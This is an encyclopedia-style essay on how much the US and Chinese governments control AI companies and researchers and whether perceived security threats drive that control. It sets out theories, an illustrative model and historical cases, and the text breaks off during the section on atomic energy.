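# State control of AI companies and researchers, and the role of perceived security threat

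## What state control of AI companies and researchers means

State control of AI companies concerns whether a company or a government decides what the company may build, release or refuse to do. In the United States, the Pentagon declared the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In April 2026, China's economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

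State control means a government's power to decide what an AI company builds, releases, sells or refuses, or where its staff may work and travel. Governments differ greatly in how much they use this power, and a common explanation is that they tighten control when they feel threatened. Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as control and what counts as a threat.

### Degrees of control

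*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in The Cairo Review, sketches a likely American path in which the government first gains visibility into what the companies are doing, then gives them conditional permission, then integrates them closely with defense and intelligence work, and seizes them only in a crisis. A slightly finer scale is useful because a state that receives a report about a model knows much less than one whose own experts have tried it. On that scale, the state is informed, has early access to models, must give permission, directs the work, or owns the company.

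A state is informed when companies have to report to it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters with the government (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2023). The companies still decided whether to release their models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (*New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, Linklaters).

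Early access goes a step further. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers give federal agencies a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to share early versions of their models with a Commerce Department testing center, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

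It is hard to judge from outside how voluntary this is. The Cairo Review essay cites reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and constant consultation, whatever the formal rule. The framework that the companies and the White House agreed on in August might have answered the question, but the government kept it private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

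A company that needs government permission cannot act on its own judgment alone. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company concluded that it could comply only by switching both off for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The Commerce Department used export controls to impose the order, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

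This directive and the executive order that disclaimed any licensing power came only ten days apart. A government can therefore skip steps on the scale, and a general policy of restraint is a weak predictor of how officials will use existing laws. The reach and duration of control matter as well as its degree. The June directive sat fairly high on the scale, but it covered two models and lasted eighteen days.

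A state directs work when it sets a company's tasks. China's commission for state-owned assets does this when it pushes the large enterprises it supervises to invest in computing capacity and support the use of AI across industry. The Pentagon penalized Anthropic for a refusal but did not compel it to do the work, so its move was not direction in this sense.

The last form of state control is ownership. Nationalization transfers a company or its assets to the state, but so far governments have mostly considered taking small stakes. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) covered the American discussion in June. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) says that OpenAI has reportedly talked about giving the US government 5 percent of its shares, and that India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for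 public support.

### Why ownership is a poor measure

Ownership belongs at the top of the scale only if the state uses it to direct the company. Kalash, who favors public stakes, wants a separate fund to hold them, with voting rights capped or suspended and no government power over what a model may output. A state with such a stake would own part of a company without directing it. It might also interfere less, because, Kalash warns, a government that profits from an AI company may hesitate to investigate it or break it up. The June directive, by contrast, took two products off the market without the government buying any shares.

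Formal ownership also mattered little in the Manus case. The company had moved from China to Singapore in June 2025, half a year before Meta bought it, according to the consultancy Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*. The law firm O’Melveny notes that the Chinese order blocking the acquisition named the Manus "project" and no particular legal entity. In the firm's reading, a company that moves abroad remains within China's reach if its founders, core technology or research facilities still have ties to the mainland.

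Neither Washington nor Beijing has seized a leading AI company, so counting nationalizations would also leave almost nothing to explain. The Cairo Review essay gives reasons that have little to do with how threatened either government feels: an American takeover would bring disputes over compensation, liability and the constitution, while Chinese officials can get most of what they want from a private company "without changing the nameplate on the door". The variation is lower on the scale, in what many writers call soft nationalization, where state control grows but companies stay privately owned.

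### Companies and people, direction and regulation

Much of an AI company's know-how is held by its staff, so governments also act on people directly. They use visas to control who may come and work, and secrecy rules to limit what researchers may publish. Certain projects are open only to people with security clearances, which are official permissions to see classified material. An exit ban is an official order that stops a person from leaving a country. China's border rules of September 2026 allow exit bans for breaches of technology-trade rules that endanger industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

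A single measure can control both companies and researchers, as the June directive did when it shut out Anthropic's foreign employees along with its foreign customers. But a state can also control one without the other. It could let a company release whatever it likes and still forbid the company's engineers to take jobs abroad, and a study that covered only rules for companies would classify that state as permissive.

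Ordinary regulation differs from state direction. It applies to every firm that sells a certain kind of product, it is meant to protect the people who use the product or are harmed by it, and regulators and courts enforce it under published rules. Kalash gives the example of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, under which the maker of software, including AI, can be liable for harm without being at fault. Such a law may greatly burden a company without any official choosing its work. Under state direction, officials tell a specific company what to do with a specific product, for the state's own purposes.

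Some measures fall between regulation and state control. Officials issued the June directive because they believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, which is a safety concern that a regulator might have. But the directive singled out one company, relied on national security powers and came in a letter without specifics. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected to this process and wanted a transparent one, set out in statute and based on technical facts. In China, the requirement to file and register models is general, as in regulation, but the authorities also use it to steer companies. Classifying such measures requires looking beyond the form of the rule to how much discretion officials keep and what they use it for.

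### Perceived threat, external threat and regime security

Perceived threat is the danger that decision-makers believe they face, whether or not they are right. Anthropic considered the reported jailbreak trivial because it revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. If the company was right, the government overreacted, but officials' belief in a threat would still explain why they acted.

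An external threat is a perceived danger from another state. Regime security is the safety of a ruling party or leader from challenge at home. The Cairo Review essay lists both kinds of danger among the conditions under which Beijing might take harsher measures. A military crisis over Taiwan would be an external threat, and a model that spreads politically sensitive information beyond the censors' reach would endanger the regime. Either could lead to the same order, and Chinese and American officials use the word "security" for many purposes, so the word alone is not enough to tell which danger they had in mind. The commission's one-sentence order on Manus gave no explanation.

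Some fears fit neither description. Much of the American concern about Mythos 5 was that criminals or other non-state groups might use it to break into computers. A measure aimed at hackers is evidence for a theory about rivalry between states only if officials also believed that a foreign government backed the hackers.

### Military-civil fusion and race framing

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining its civilian and military economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and facilities. The policy sets out what the state wants but doesn't show how far AI companies actually take part. There is no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in military work, according to the Cairo Review essay, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies already use models from American developers.

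Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. The US government's plan of July 2025 set out how the country would win what it called the "AI race", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Journalists also use the frame. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), a report on the Chinese exit bans, described the US and China as "locked in a tech race".

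### How American and Chinese AI companies are placed

The leading AI developers in the United States and China are mostly private firms, and both governments depend on them for progress. American officials influence these companies by buying from them, writing conditions into contracts, and using export and procurement law. A company can turn down a contract or sue, and Anthropic has done both. American officials also rely on companies' promises. In December 2026 a White House task force set a deadline for companies that had signed a voluntary accord to appoint outside auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Chinese officials have more ways to influence companies. They can work through the Communist Party's own channels and through administrative guidance, meaning instructions that a firm follows without a formal legal order.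 They also control data rules, security reviews, state purchasing and much of the supply of computing power. Because they have less need of public commands, a count of published orders will understate Chinese control relative to American control.

### What would show that threat causes control

The claim that threat causes control means that officials would have controlled less if they had felt safer, which nobody can observe directly. Internal records would support the claim if they showed officials discussing the danger before they chose the measure, not only when they announced it. Evidence that control falls hardest on the products and people connected to the danger, and eases when the danger passes, would also support it. The June directive fits this pattern fairly well because it applied only to the two models in question, not to Anthropic's others, and ended once new safeguards were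 in place. Comparing states that have similar companies and laws but differ in how threatened they feel would provide further evidence.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a perceived threat led to state control. A more powerful model alarms officials, but it is also more useful to them, and armed forces that rely on a model will want guaranteed access to it even if no rival has done anything new. Other motives are usually present too. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a polemic against such control, observes that supporters of control appeal to safety, jobs and the sharing of wealth as well as to security. Even judges with the evidence before them can disagree about motive. According to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026), a federal judge in San Francisco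 found that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation" against a company that posed no meaningful threat. A month later, an appeals court in Washington, ruling on a parallel designation under a different law, found the security reasons reasonable and rejected the charge of retaliation. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

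Official reasons are also weak evidence of motive, because an official who wants to use a national security power has to cite national security, whatever the real motive. Causation can also run the other way, with each government's control adding to the threat that the other perceives. According to the Cairo Review essay, Chinese analysts read the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values stand in its way, while American analysts take Beijing's steering of its AI companies to mean that it has effectively nationalized them.

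Perceived threat might also lead governments to loosen control. Executive Order 14409 credits the American lead in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with rules, and officials who believe they are in a race may decide that speed is the best protection. If perceived threat rises and control stays flat or falls, that counts against the common explanation that threat leads to tighter control, unless its defenders can say in advance when a government that feels threatened won't tighten control.

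## Theories of why threat leads to control

Political scientists have several theories of how threat leads to state control. They disagree about what creates pressure for control and what can limit it.

### War and the garrison state

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell described a possible future in which soldiers, the "specialists on violence", replace businessmen as the most powerful group in society. He argued that aerial bombing can put civilians in as much danger as troops, which he called the "socialization of danger", and that air war turns the whole country into a single technical enterprise. Whoever directs the fighting must then also manage production, staffing and public morale. Officers learn the skills of civilian managers and take over decisions that companies and legislatures used to make, until no organized economic life remains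 outside the government. Scientists and engineers keep some room for originality because they can demonstrate that their inventions improve fighting power.

Lasswell also expected the rulers of such a state to depend on war scares to keep people willing to go without consumer goods. In that case, control would produce the perceived threat. A country with tight control and widespread fear fits his account whichever came first, so finding both does not show that threat causes control.

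Lasswell called the garrison state probable but "not inevitable", and he did not count as one a government that gives its armed forces temporary emergency powers. The short-lived June directive against Anthropic is therefore poor evidence for a garrison state. The main objection to the theory is that the United States, which Lasswell named as a candidate along with Japan, Germany and Russia, still had elections, rival parties and privately owned arms makers after more than four decades of Cold War.

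*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (Friedberg, 2000) starts from the historian Charles Tilly's account of Europe, where rulers who faced war built strong states to get the taxes, conscripts and officials they needed. The United States had no dangerous neighbors for its first century and a half and could do without such a state. After the Second World War it came under pressure to build one, but there was strong resistance. The separation of powers gave opponents of a larger state many chances to block it. Belief in limited government was widespread, even among some of the highest officials. People who opposed a program for selfish reasons could also damage it by calling it "statist".

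Friedberg examined how the US government raised money and manpower between 1945 and about 1961, and how it directed arms production, military research and the industries that supported defense. In each area he found serious proposals that would have required a more powerful and intrusive state, but they failed. In his account, threat pushes governments toward control, but domestic institutions and ideas determine how much control a government gains.

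According to the Claremont Review of Books, the common view among academics is that the United States did build a garrison state, and it cites Michael Hogan's *A Cross of Iron* as an example. Friedberg accepts that the state grew a great deal but argues that it grew less than the danger seemed to require. That claim is harder to prove because it depends on a judgment about what else could have happened.

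The political scientist Stephen Krasner raised another objection, arguing that nuclear weapons allowed even a weak government to have the world's most formidable armed forces. On this view, Washington left the economy fairly free because it had little need to control it. Friedberg replies that the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons but kept a far stronger state, and that influential Americans wanted heavier mobilization despite the bomb. The Soviet comparison shows that nuclear weapons alone didn't determine how strong a state became, although the two countries differed in much more than their attitude to government. Krasner's point still matters for AI, because a government gains little by directing private companies if they already supply what its armed forces want, however threatened it feels.

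### How an issue becomes a security matter

Lasswell and Friedberg mostly took the danger as given. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, asked how people come to see something as a danger. Their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* kept the traditional idea that security is about survival, but applied it to the environment, the economy, society and politics as well as to military affairs (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025).

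They called the process securitization and treated it as a speech act, a statement that changes a situation by being made, as a promise does. A speaker, usually an official, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing people value, such as the nation or the economy. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take exceptional measures. The 1998 book describes these as measures "beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*). According to a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, quoted in Stritzel (2007), securitization succeeds only when a political community comes to agree that the threat is existential.

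In the case of AI, officials would say that the country may not survive if a rival builds the most powerful models first. Legislators, judges or voters would come to agree. Officials could then order a company to withdraw a product without the notice, evidence or hearing that the law normally requires. A rule that makes every software company report security flaws would not be an example of this, even if officials justified it on security grounds, because it stays within ordinary politics.

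The theory's main weakness is that it describes how officials securitize an issue but doesn't explain why they choose to. An official who fears a foreign attack and one who wants a larger budget could give the same speech. The theory therefore cannot predict when threats will lead to control without an account of motives. Scholars also disagree about whether the word "security" has an effect on its own or only when used by speakers who already hold authority.

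The audience is also hard to identify when officials act in private. Nobody outside the government had a chance to accept or reject the argument for the June directive before officials issued it. Counting a small group of officials as the audience would mean that almost any government decision had an audience that accepted it. In a one-party state, officials may have to persuade their colleagues more than the public. Jinghan Zeng has nonetheless used the theory to study how Chinese officials came to treat AI as a security matter.

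### Party control in China and the security dilemma

In China, fear of foreign enemies is hard to separate from fear of losing power at home. *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022), by Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, traces the Communist Party's growing control over companies to both. Large protests in Tibet in 2008 and Xinjiang in 2009, and then the Arab Spring, made Chinese leaders more anxious about the party's survival. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 showed how heavily the economy depended on exports. In 2013 and 2014, disclosures by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed that the NSA had broken into servers at the Chinese company Huawei. This increased Chinese fears of depending on Western technology.

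China's leadership responded by putting political control and the prevention of risk ahead of rapid growth. Pearson and colleagues call the result "party-state capitalism". Under ordinary state capitalism, a government uses ownership, cheap credit and industrial policy to help selected industries grow. Under party-state capitalism, the party also exerts influence inside companies the state does not own. By 2018, 73 percent of firms outside the state sector had party cells, or internal branches of the party. State investment companies bought stakes, generally of less than 3 percent, in private firms in strategic industries. In 2016 the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, bought 1 percent of a Beijing internet company and appointed a director who could veto the company's content. China also passed laws that gave companies security duties, including a 2017 law that requires organizations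 and citizens to support intelligence work.

Some of these measures protect the party more clearly than the country. A veto over what an internet company publishes, for example, does little to defend against a foreign army. Pearson and colleagues also describe the property developer Ren Zhiqiang, who received an eighteen-year sentence for corruption after he called Xi Jinping a clown. Other cases have several plausible motives. The authorities halted the 2020 stock market listing of Jack Ma's Ant Group after he publicly criticized financial regulators, but the regulators were also worried about competition and financial risk.

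The new model alarmed foreign governments, which could no longer distinguish companies from the party. In 2019 and 2020, many wealthy democracies that had let Huawei bid to build their 5G networks decided to exclude it. Such restrictions made Beijing feel less secure and pushed it further toward self-reliance. Political scientists call this pattern a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, and their reactions leave the first state no safer than before.

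In AI, the dilemma could lead each state to take more control of its own companies because its rival has done so. Pearson and colleagues found some movement in this direction in the United States, where officials called for large state investment in technology and for limits on American firms' investment in China. "We're being backed into a more intrusive set of government policies," one State Department adviser said. But most of the measures in their study restricted Chinese companies, and few dictated what American companies made. The study therefore provides much stronger evidence that Chinese control led to foreign restrictions than that it led to American control of American firms.

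Realists offer a competing explanation. They explain world politics mainly by the balance of power between states, so they would expect a rising China to alarm the United States whatever its economic system. Pearson and colleagues accept that this fits much of their evidence, but they object that classical realism doesn't predict a conflict centered on economics and private firms. This objection is only partly convincing. A realist could answer that firms matter now simply because they make the technology on which military power depends. Another difficulty is that China's leaders came to fear domestic unrest and foreign pressure in the same years, so it is impossible to tell from the timing of the new controls which fear mattered more.

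### What makes a technology strategic

Theories about threats also have to explain why officials single out some technologies. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a formula for how much high-level government attention an asset deserves:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

In this formula, importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-makers, so companies or individual branches of the armed forces, left to themselves, give the asset too little attention. "Nationalization" here means how far the externality helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership, so "rivalry" is a clearer name for it.

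Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset with a very low score on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are essential to an army, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they involve no important externality. Even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if governments already take all their effects into account. Basic medical research has large benefits for people who didn't pay for it, but those benefits also spread to rival nations.

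Ding and Dafoe describe three ways an asset can produce strategic externalities. Some industries, such as aircraft engines, have such high barriers to entry that private investors invest too little. Some technologies, such as railroads in the nineteenth century, bring benefits across the economy that their builders cannot capture. And some goods come from so few suppliers that an enemy can cut them off. In the First World War, a British blockade stopped Germany from importing Chilean nitrates, which were used to make explosives. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's supply.

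A frontier AI model with strong hacking ability would score high on importance because it could find ways into an enemy's networks and help repair one's own. The externality is also large. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm, rather than the developer. If defenders use it to fix a widely used program, millions of people benefit without paying the developer.

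Rivalry is harder to judge because it depends on how people use the model. Fixing a flaw in software used worldwide protects Chinese users as much as American ones, while a flaw that an intelligence agency finds and keeps secret helps only that agency's country. The Cairo Review essay cites reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which would be a highly rivalrous use. Criminal attacks may harm every country, so they can justify strict safety rules without making the model strategic in Ding and Dafoe's sense.

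Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and a hacking model scores 0.9 for importance, 0.8 for externality and 0.9 for rivalry. Multiplying the scores gives a strategic level of about 0.65. If a rival country then obtains an equally good model and the rivalry score falls to 0.2, the strategic level drops to about 0.14. There is now less reason to keep the model from the rival, but just as much reason to protect hospitals from hacking, because the model is as dangerous as before.

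The main objection to using this theory here is that Ding and Dafoe wrote about what governments should treat as strategic, and governments often get it wrong. In 1986 the United States designated its whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many of the tools were standard products that no single country dominated, and the limits also held back new European suppliers that were reducing American dependence on Japan. Yet military planners overlooked Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fiber needed for missiles and rockets, until it announced in 1988 that it was closing. Officials act on perceived importance and rivalry, so a formula based on actual importance and rivalry cannot predict their mistakes. A high score also doesn't mean that the state should take over, since Ding and Dafoe warn that wasteful government intervention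 could do more harm than the market failure it is meant to correct.

### Explanations other than threat

The most obvious alternative explanation for differences in control is regime type, and how threatened governments feel may matter little. A one-party state faces no independent courts or opposition parties, so it may control companies more tightly than a democracy at every level of danger. This would explain a lasting difference between China and the United States. It explains changes over a few years less well, because both countries have tightened control over technology companies without changing their form of government.

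Legal limits can also differ between democracies. Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official, said in 2019 that the US government had no authority to tear down the barriers between civilian and military institutions, as China was trying to do, and did not want that authority. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defense and control the distribution of scarce materials. Read literally, the act might let the government monopolize the computing power needed for the largest models and so stop private companies from training them. Whether it could do so in practice without Congress or the courts is disputed.

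A government may have the legal power to direct a company but lack the ability to do so. In the 1980s the Pentagon used about 400 programming languages and variants in its weapons systems and knew that this was causing delays and extra costs. It tried to introduce a standard language, Ada, but according to Ding and Dafoe the armed services fought the effort, and the responsible office never had a budget above $7 million. The Air Force sent nobody to a conference on common standards. Since the Pentagon could not get its own services to agree on software, it would probably have struggled to run a software company.

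Dependence on private expertise can lead a state either to tighten control over AI companies or to hold back. It gives armed forces a reason to demand guaranteed access to a company's model, but the model's further development also depends on researchers who may leave if officials start giving them orders. The Cairo Review essay describes a "paradox of control" in China, where Beijing can easily compel AI companies to cooperate but could slow their progress by doing so. In policy documents, Beijing promises researchers better pay and freedom to move between companies and institutes, and promises support for private firms, which suggests that officials see this risk.

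Regime security is a rival explanation to external threat. Rulers who fear their own public have a reason to control what chatbots say about politics, even when relations with other countries are calm.

Officials and companies can also use a foreign threat to serve their own interests. A ministry can gain money and authority, and companies can gain subsidies or protection from competitors. Ding and Dafoe observe that interest groups tend to apply the word "strategic" very broadly. But companies do not always want more security policy. Pearson and colleagues found that American business generally opposed a break with China, and the semiconductor industry feared losing a market that supplied about a third of its revenue. AI developers have more mixed interests. They need government help with electricity, permits and chips, and some of their leaders have compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons.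 The Cairo Review essay points out that such comparisons are an argument for exceptional state authority over the same companies.

### An illustrative model

A small model can show how threat and the cost of control work together. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not estimate any real government's behavior. Let *t* be the perceived threat, *b* the gain from control, *k* a cost factor, and *c* the degree of control, from 0 for none to 1 for complete direction of the company. The state chooses *c* to maximize

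*t·b·c − k·c²/2*

The first term is the safety that the state expects to gain. The second is the cost of control, which rises faster and faster as control tightens: asking for a report costs little, while giving orders to the research staff may drive them out. The state should keep tightening control until the next small step would cost as much as it gains. That happens when *t·b = k·c*, so the best choice is

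*c = t·b/k*

With *b* = 1, *t* = 1 and *k* = 2, the state chooses a control level of 0.5. If the threat doubles to 2 and nothing else changes, control rises to 1. But if the threat doubles and the cost factor *k* rises from 2 to 8, control falls to 0.25. A greater threat therefore raises control only if *t·b* grows by a larger proportion than *k*.

During a technological race, state control could do more harm as threat rises, because losing a month of progress or a few leading researchers matters more when a rival is close behind. Foreign customers may also turn to other suppliers. The Cairo Review essay suggests that American restrictions make Chinese open models more attractive, because Washington cannot switch them off.

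In these terms, Lasswell expected *t* to rise and *k* to fall as resistance collapsed. Friedberg argued that American institutions and beliefs kept *k* high. Successful securitization raises the audience's perception of threat and lowers the political cost of exceptional measures.

The model can represent a security dilemma if each state's perceived threat depends partly on what the other does. Suppose two identical states, with *b* = 1 and *k* = 2 as before, each perceive a threat of 1 plus half of the other's degree of control. If both start with control at 0.5, each perceives a threat of 1.25 and raises control to 0.625. Each increase raises the other's perceived threat again, so both continue in smaller and smaller steps until they reach about 0.67. Both end with a third more control than they first wanted, although neither has become more hostile.

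The model assumes that a government acts like one person with one aim, which no government does, and it reduces very different kinds of control to one number. Nobody can measure *t*, *b* or *k* directly. If control falls during a crisis, someone can always say afterwards that costs must have risen, so the model is useful only if its users state in advance what would raise or lower the cost.

### Proposed triggers for fuller control

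Some writers have tried to predict what would bring governments closer to taking over AI companies. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 or 2028. AGI means AI that can match people at almost any mental task. He compared the project to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that later in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. As of December 2026 the leading American developers were still private companies, though the period Aschenbrenner predicted had not ended.

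Other forecasters think that such a project is unlikely, and expect soft nationalization instead. They argue that a takeover would be legally difficult, would remove the competition that drives progress, and would involve some of the largest corporations in the world. In their view Washington will combine smaller measures as its security concerns grow, and will buy or seize a company only as a last resort. They illustrate this with three imaginary scenarios:

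- In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of leading researchers with huge salaries. Washington restricts where key researchers may work and travel, and stations officials at the main AI companies.
- In 2029, American intelligence agencies learn that China is close to having swarms of autonomous combat drones. Washington makes AI companies devote substantial resources to military work, requires security clearances for key staff, and puts government representatives on company boards.
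- In 2035, a biotechnology startup develops an AI system that can design viruses to attack particular ethnic groups. Washington buys the whole company and bans private research of the same kind.

In these scenarios, a dangerous invention at home leads to the tightest control, while a rival's military advance leads to only moderate control. Even writers who expect security fears to drive state control do not assume that the external threat matters most.

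The Cairo Review essay lists four triggers for government control in the United States: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that officials discover too late or cannot evaluate, military dependence on private models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Only the last is clearly an external threat. Military dependence can develop without one, and missing a major advance might mainly persuade officials that they need more information.

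According to the essay, Beijing might take harsher measures if an indispensable company resisted official guidance, or if an AI model caused a serious safety or political incident. It might also do so in a military crisis, or if sanctions cut off computing power. Other possible triggers are American companies crossing a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities, and Chinese companies using foreign computing power or investment in ways that put them beyond Beijing's control. Even then, the essay predicts tighter licensing, compulsory access and direct instructions before any seizure.

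These lists are useful because they name events that outsiders can often observe, and they can be tested against later episodes in both countries. But they are very broad. If almost any crisis counts as a trigger, one will precede almost any new measure, so finding one afterwards proves little. A fair test must also include cases in which a trigger occurred and the government did not tighten control.

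### Predictions that evidence could refute

The theories lead to five predictions:

1. If external threat drives control, governments will tighten it after learning of a rival's advance, and mainly over the products and people connected with that advance. The prediction fails if control usually tightens without such news, or falls mainly on companies that have annoyed officials.

2. If cost holds control back, governments that feel equally threatened will control companies less where courts can overturn orders and researchers can easily leave. The prediction fails if these obstacles make no difference to what governments do.

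3. If securitization explains exceptional measures, officials will first persuade an identifiable audience that survival is at stake, and will drop or soften their plans when it refuses. The prediction fails if they regularly act before seeking acceptance, or go ahead after a refusal.

4. If there is a security dilemma over companies, new Chinese control over Chinese AI firms will lead to more American control over American ones, or the reverse, and internal records will show officials reacting to the rival's move. The prediction fails if both governments are responding separately to the same new models, or if one loosens control when the other tightens it.

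5. If regime security matters more than external threat in China, the strictest controls will fall on AI that reaches the Chinese public and could spread political criticism. The prediction fails if officials tolerate such systems while strictly controlling those with military value.

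## Historical cases: radio, jet engines, atomic energy and cryptography

Long before AI, governments had to decide how far to control technologies vital to security. In most of the well-known cases, war or the fear of war made control politically possible. But some officials had wanted control earlier for other reasons, and how much of it lasted depended on the law, who owned the technology and who else knew how to make it.

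### Radio, 1916 to 1920

By 1912 the only important radio operating company in the United States was a subsidiary of the British firm Marconi. American officials came to believe that Britain meant to dominate radio after the First World War, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). The Navy also complained about undisciplined operators and interference between stations.

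A 1912 law let the president close or take over private radio stations in war or public danger. In November 1916, with the country still at peace, a government committee drafted a bill that would extend this power to peacetime and let government stations compete for commercial messages. A month later, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to provide for buying every commercial station within two years. Marconi led the opposition. Many radio engineers and most amateur groups joined it, arguing that state competition would leave inventors without a market.

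Congress had still not acted on March 30, 1917, a week before the United States entered the war. That day Daniels (1917), in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*, called private stations "a serious menace to our neutrality" and said that authority to take them over when war broke out was not enough. On April 6, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the takeover of stations needed for naval communication "to insure the proper conduct of the war", as CTA's *The Day Radio Died* recounts. The Navy took over 59 stations. It also bought the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and Marconi's coastal stations, which left the government owning nearly all the country's coastal stations.

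After the armistice, Daniels asked Congress to make the monopoly permanent. By then officials were arguing that it would help the country carry out international agreements and prevent interference with messages to the fleet, according to *Radio Control By Government Urged in Bill*, a newspaper report from before the hearings. One congressman accused Daniels of spending public money on stations that Congress had declined to buy. The Republicans, who favored private industry, had just won both chambers, and in January 1919 the House committee unanimously shelved the bill. Wilson approved returning the private stations to their owners from March 1920. Navy stations could still carry commercial messages where private service was lacking, and Congress made that permission permanent in 1927.

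The takeover began with the war and ended after it, as a theory based on threat would predict. But the Navy's plan predated American entry into the war, and Daniels still supported it in his last annual report, so the war was more an opportunity for the Navy than a motive. Howeth, a retired navy captain, records that after Congress refused, most naval officials backed a strong private company under American control as another way to reduce British influence. That company became the Radio Corporation of America.

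### Power Jets, 1944

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, had trouble raising money for his jet engine until the threat of war encouraged Britain to rearm in the mid-1930s, according to the Science Museum's *Power jets Turbojet engine*. The Spectator (1951) reported that in July 1939, with war imminent, the government agreed to pay for all future work by his company, Power Jets. The company remained privately owned at that stage.

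Nationalization came nearly five years later. Whittle himself had proposed nationalizing the whole gas turbine industry in April 1943, according to the timeline *Power Jets a brief resumé*. He argued that only Power Jets' shareholders had risked private money, while other companies had received Power Jets' patents and know-how along with government contracts. In October 1943, Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, decided to take over only Power Jets.

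Cripps told Parliament in April 1944 that Britain needed a permanent, government-owned research center for gas turbines (Hansard, 1944). He said the next day that private firms would go on developing engines and would receive the center's results (Hansard). Opposition came mainly from small shareholders who thought the terms unfair. Cripps replied that he had negotiated with the directors and that shareholders could vote (Hansard). The shareholders accepted £135,563 for the company's assets (Grace's Guide).

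The company remained state-owned after the war and became the National Gas Turbine Establishment in June 1946, according to The National Archives' *Records of the National Gas Turbine Establishment and predecessors*. Fear of Germany explains the funding of 1939 much better than the purchase of 1944, which Cripps justified by the long-term needs of research. Nahum (2002), a doctoral thesis on the British state and the aircraft industry, discusses the jet alongside the ministry's plans for the postwar industry. The purchase gave the state little control over how jet engines developed, because the large engine makers remained private.

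### Atomic energy after 1945

Fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, the United States set up the Manhattan Project, which the Army ran under strict secrecy. The first postwar plan for atomic energy, the May-Johnson bill, would have kept a large role for the military. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes how scientists who had built the bomb became political activists in the debate over control.

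Campaigners won civilian management of U.S. atomic energy, but not free exchange of information. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The commission also owned every plant able to make enough of this material for a bomb, although private contractors could run the plants. Anyone who already owned fissionable material received compensation. The act abolished patents on inventions useful only for nuclear weapons or for producing fissionable material.

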